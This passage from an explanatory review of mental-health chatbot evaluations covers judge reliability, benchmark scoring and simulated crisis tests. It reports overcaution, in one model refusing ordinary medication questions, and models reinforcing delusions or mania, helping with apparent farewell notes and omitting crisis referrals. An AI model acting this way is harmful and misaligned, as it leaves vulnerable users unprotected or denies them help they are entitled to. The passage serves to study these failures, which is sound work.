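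Separate reporting still requires a large number of conversations. If a chatbot passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate p could plausibly be as high as the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

After 90 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure, all with the kind of person for whom the failure is possible.

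Running each test only once can also be misleading. In tests of three models in Mexican Spanish, even the steadiest model scored anywhere from 2 to 10 on one measure of crisis handling across five runs of the same test. The models' overall averages were within 0.74 points of each other, although their scores on single measures differed by up to 6 points. Finding out whether the models handle a crisis worse in Spanish than in English would require running the same cases in both languages, since these tests did not include English.

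### Whether a judge can find the harmful replies

The six clinicians in the VERA-MH study had 8 to 21 years of experience and did not know which chatbot they were rating. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their answers determined the ratings. They agreed with each other much more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77) than Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, who used broader criteria.

Some of that agreement comes from pooling the five dimensions. Chatbots nearly always detected risk and often failed to confirm it, so two clinicians who knew only this pattern would agree more often than the chance rate used in the pooled calculation. When two clinicians gave different ratings, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" (63 of 229 cases). The rubric makes this split likely because a single direct question about suicide can separate the best rating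 from the worst, and clinicians may differ on whether a question was direct enough.

With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha was 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. For a fairer comparison, Bentley and colleagues also treated the judge as one more rater. Overall agreement fell only from 0.77 to 0.76, so the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other.

The judge was less reliable on the cases that matter most, the 106 that clinicians rated by consensus as having "high potential for harm". Of four LLM judges, the best found 90 of these and the worst found 82, so a developer who relied on just one would miss 15% to 23% of them. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several judges, which would help if the judges overlook different cases.

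Newer chatbots may also be harder to judge. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 when it judged its own conversations and 0.71 when it judged Gemini 3's. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations, so the gap may not be due to favouritism. Practice ratings had suggested that long replies covering several subjects were harder to rate consistently.

All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. They also gave the simulated users only 2.89 out of 5 for communicating realistically. The benchmark has changed since the study, and in September Spring Health (2026) asked for public comments on a new rubric for people at risk of harm from others. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark as a test of safety, so a chatbot could pass it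 without helping anyone feel better.

### Different criteria for each conversation

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health are not in immediate danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, so researchers knew less about other conversations. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on a benchmark that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people who are supporting someone else.

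DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a news brief written by a language model, reports that MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four criteria per conversation. It also reports that the experts cover 19 languages and 22 countries. The conversations range from non-urgent problems to emergencies, and the simulated users include adolescents, adults and carers.

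HealthBench, an older OpenAI benchmark for health conversations, shows how weighted criteria become a score. A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is

score = points for the criteria met / total positive points

Criteria that describe faults carry negative points. The table shows this scoring for an invented reply to the woman who wrote that she wouldn't be anyone's problem much longer.

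| Invented criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether she is thinking about suicide | 10 | No |
| Gives a crisis line that she can use | 7 | Yes |
| Acknowledges that her sister's silence hurts | 5 | Yes |
| Encourages her to contact someone she trusts | 5 | Yes |
| States that her sister is punishing her | −6 | No |

The reply scores 17 out of 27, or 0.63. If it also included the claim that her sister was punishing her, it would score 11 out of 27, or 0.41. Criteria written for one conversation can thus penalise endorsing such a claim, which general empathy rubrics tend to overlook. But the weights also let warmth and a referral partly make up for not asking about suicide, by an amount that depends on whoever sets them.

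*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this scoring rule to the mental-health conversations in HealthBench. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations but no labels for medical subjects, so a developer can report a good overall score without showing how a model handles depression. To find the mental-health conversations, the researchers had a language model pick out likely ones. Three clinicians then reviewed these, mixed with 150 that the model had rejected, without being told which were which. The clinicians accepted 9 of the 150 (6%), so the researchers searched the rejected conversations again. The final set has 610 conversations.

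Flathers and colleagues then tested 20 models with judges from three companies. Kimi K2.6 had the highest average, 0.627, but was statistically tied with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models from three companies scored lower than their predecessors. Kimi K3, for example, averaged 0.568. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores about 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

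How a model handles conversations about suicide or self-harm has little effect on these averages. The clinicians placed 112 of the 610 conversations under mental health around pregnancy and birth, 84 under anxiety, and only 19 under suicide or self-harm. If Kimi K2.6 did as well on those 19 as on the rest, replacing all 19 scores with zero would lower its average by 0.02. It would drop from first place to fifth, but the gaps among the top five would still be small enough to be due to chance.

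The rule can also give refusals misleading scores. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer 10 of the conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians, and scored at or near zero on each. A refusal doesn't help someone with an ordinary question about side effects, but it is usually less dangerous than wrong advice, which could also score zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both report MentalHealthBench results separately from the results of tests with adversarial simulated users. This is sensible, because a model can answer everyday problems well and still give in to a user who keeps pressing it for something harmful.

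### Older and newer models in a simulated crisis

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published one of the largest tests of this kind in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Each user had about four conversations of roughly 20 messages with each variant. Using the same users throughout let Transluce compare models across years, developers and configurations.

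LLM judges scored 14 behaviours separately. More than 30 clinical experts, including people from Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association, helped to define the behaviours. Clinicians understand well how half of them affect people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. Transluce checked the simulated users and judges using human labels, automated tests and anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude. It also released the transcripts, the rubrics and more than a million judging results, so other researchers can check the judges against clinicians' ratings of a sample.

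Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, and they more often helped people connect with human support. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows that buyers can't assume all new models are equally safe.

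Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote stories about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. Such cases are hard to score because a good supporter might also suggest that the woman write to her sister. If the letter thanks her sister for everything and asks her to take the cat, though, the chatbot may be helping her prepare for suicide. A rubric that penalised all writing about death would also penalise helping a novelist, or a mourner with a eulogy. The judge has to consider whether the chatbot noticed the signs and asked about them.

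Transluce tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which gave it special access for the evaluation. Transluce published a template of the legal agreements and a statement on its independence.

### Developer access and consumer apps

Most evaluators test a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send it messages from their own software. The public mostly uses apps such as ChatGPT, where the company may add instructions, filters and notices. A model could therefore behave better in the app than in a test.

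Transluce used its special access to test this and found that, apart from banners that show crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API. Tests through the API are therefore a reasonable guide to what a chatbot will write in its app, though a particular model may be an exception.

The banners complicate any count of referrals. If the woman's screen shows a crisis line above a reply that doesn't mention one, a judge who reads only the reply will correctly record that the model made no referral, but will miss the one she saw. A banner also can't replace questions about whether she is safe or why she doesn't want to call, so it makes sense to report banners and replies separately.

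In its comparison over time, Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because they are no longer available in their developers' apps. The test may therefore have left out safeguards that people had when they used GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### Distress recognised, but no referral

Scale AI's DistressBench, from October 2026, measures whether models direct people in crisis to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35% of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correctly identified the distress but did not refer the person to a resource such as a suicide hotline. The 35% is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as the headline says, so every chatbot could fail sometimes or a few could account for most of the failures. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes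 the same pattern, apparently from the same research.

The problem was worst in multi-turn conversations, where the models tended to continue with empathetic language instead of suggesting practical help. Benchmarks that score only one reply would underestimate it. A chatbot that responds this way can also do well on EPITOME and badly on this benchmark, because EPITOME gives no points for a referral.

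The 35% can be consistent with the improvement that Transluce found, because a model can refer people more often than its predecessor and still omit a third of the referrals it should make. It can also be consistent with the conclusion of Vowels and colleagues that current models can do remarkably well in K-Bench's high-risk conversations, because the benchmarks define success differently. A chatbot that explores someone's reasons for living and agrees on a plan for the night could get good marks for much of K-Bench and still count as a failure in DistressBench if it never mentions outside help.

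Referrals are easy to count, but a developer could get a perfect referral rate by adding a hotline number to every reply, even when the person is only annoyed about a parking ticket. VERA-MH discourages this by penalizing false alarms and resources that overwhelm the person or don't suit them. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggested that even an appropriate referral may have no effect. A referral rate measures how often the chatbot took a necessary step, but only following up with people can show whether they got help.

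### Tests for encouraged dependence

The risks of companionship develop more slowly. Someone may come to prefer a chatbot to friends, or put off obligations to talk to it, even if no single reply is dangerous.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance and compared the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update from October. OpenAI reported that, across its mental health work, 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

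A benchmark for emotional reliance can help developers remove replies like "You'll always have me" before anyone reads them. But a chatbot that avoids every such phrase could still become the only one a user talks to, because it is always available and responds patiently however often she brings up her sister.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, presents a broader benchmark, led by the MIT Media Lab, that covers effects on learning, relationships, health and other parts of life. It has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, and outside researchers can submit more if they supply evidence for them. Each metric is a description of a behaviour that a judge can observe, with a label for whether it is good or bad for the user. For example, helping a student reason towards an answer is labelled as good.

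Ten models took part in 48,540 simulated conversations, six per model for each metric. They showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. Emotional support was a common strength, so a developer who compared models only on how supportive they were would see small differences and miss the larger ones in avoiding harm.

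The LLM judge agreed with the majority of the experts who reviewed a case 83.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.667. These figures imply chance agreement of 50%, so the high agreement is not explained by one verdict being far more common than the other. Scores for single metrics are still rough because each is based on six conversations, so one conversation changes a model's score by 17 percentage points. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of benchmark, the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each metric. For someone choosing a chatbot for a lonely teenager, the relevant metrics are a better guide than the overall rank.

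### What short conversations leave out

Dependence develops over weeks or months, but most of these tests cover less than an hour's worth of messages. VERA-MH's validation study, for example, stopped each conversation after 20 turns or 4,000 words. Running twenty conversations with new simulated users does not reproduce one person returning on twenty nights. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to this kind of repeated use, and it found an effect on people's satisfaction with their friends and relatives that transcripts could not have shown.

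A chatbot that remembers the woman's earlier conversations can notice that she has slept badly for a month and ask about it. It can also store her guess that her sister is punishing her and later treat it as fact. Neither behaviour will appear in a test that begins with an empty history. Researchers could run several sessions with the same simulated person, with memory turned on and then off, and check whether the chatbot starts treating guesses as facts.

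Attachment is difficult to measure even with real users, because daily conversations with a chatbot might be a problem for someone who has stopped seeing friends but help someone who is housebound and had nobody to talk to before. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know how much contact each person had with other people at the start, not just how many messages they sent. They would also need a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot reduced that contact or lonely people used it more.

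Products for younger users need their own tests because a reply that suits an adult may be wrong for a child. A chatbot might suggest a friend to a 40-year-old who says she can't talk to her parents, but if a 13-year-old says the same thing, it may need to find out whether the child is safe at home and which other adult could help. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the advocacy group Common Sense Media extensively tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found failures in five key areas.

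Researchers also disagree on whether it is good to keep someone talking. Ye and colleagues counted it as a failure when simulated users left EmoHarbor conversations early, and Yang and colleagues scored engagement as a merit. In a test for dependence, keeping users talking could be a fault. Both views can be right, depending on the person's situation. If a user has just said that she has pills in front of her and nobody has reached her yet, the chatbot should probably try to keep her in the conversation. If it is one in the morning and she says that she might finally sleep, a question that keeps her online for another hour would raise the engagement score but leave her more tired.
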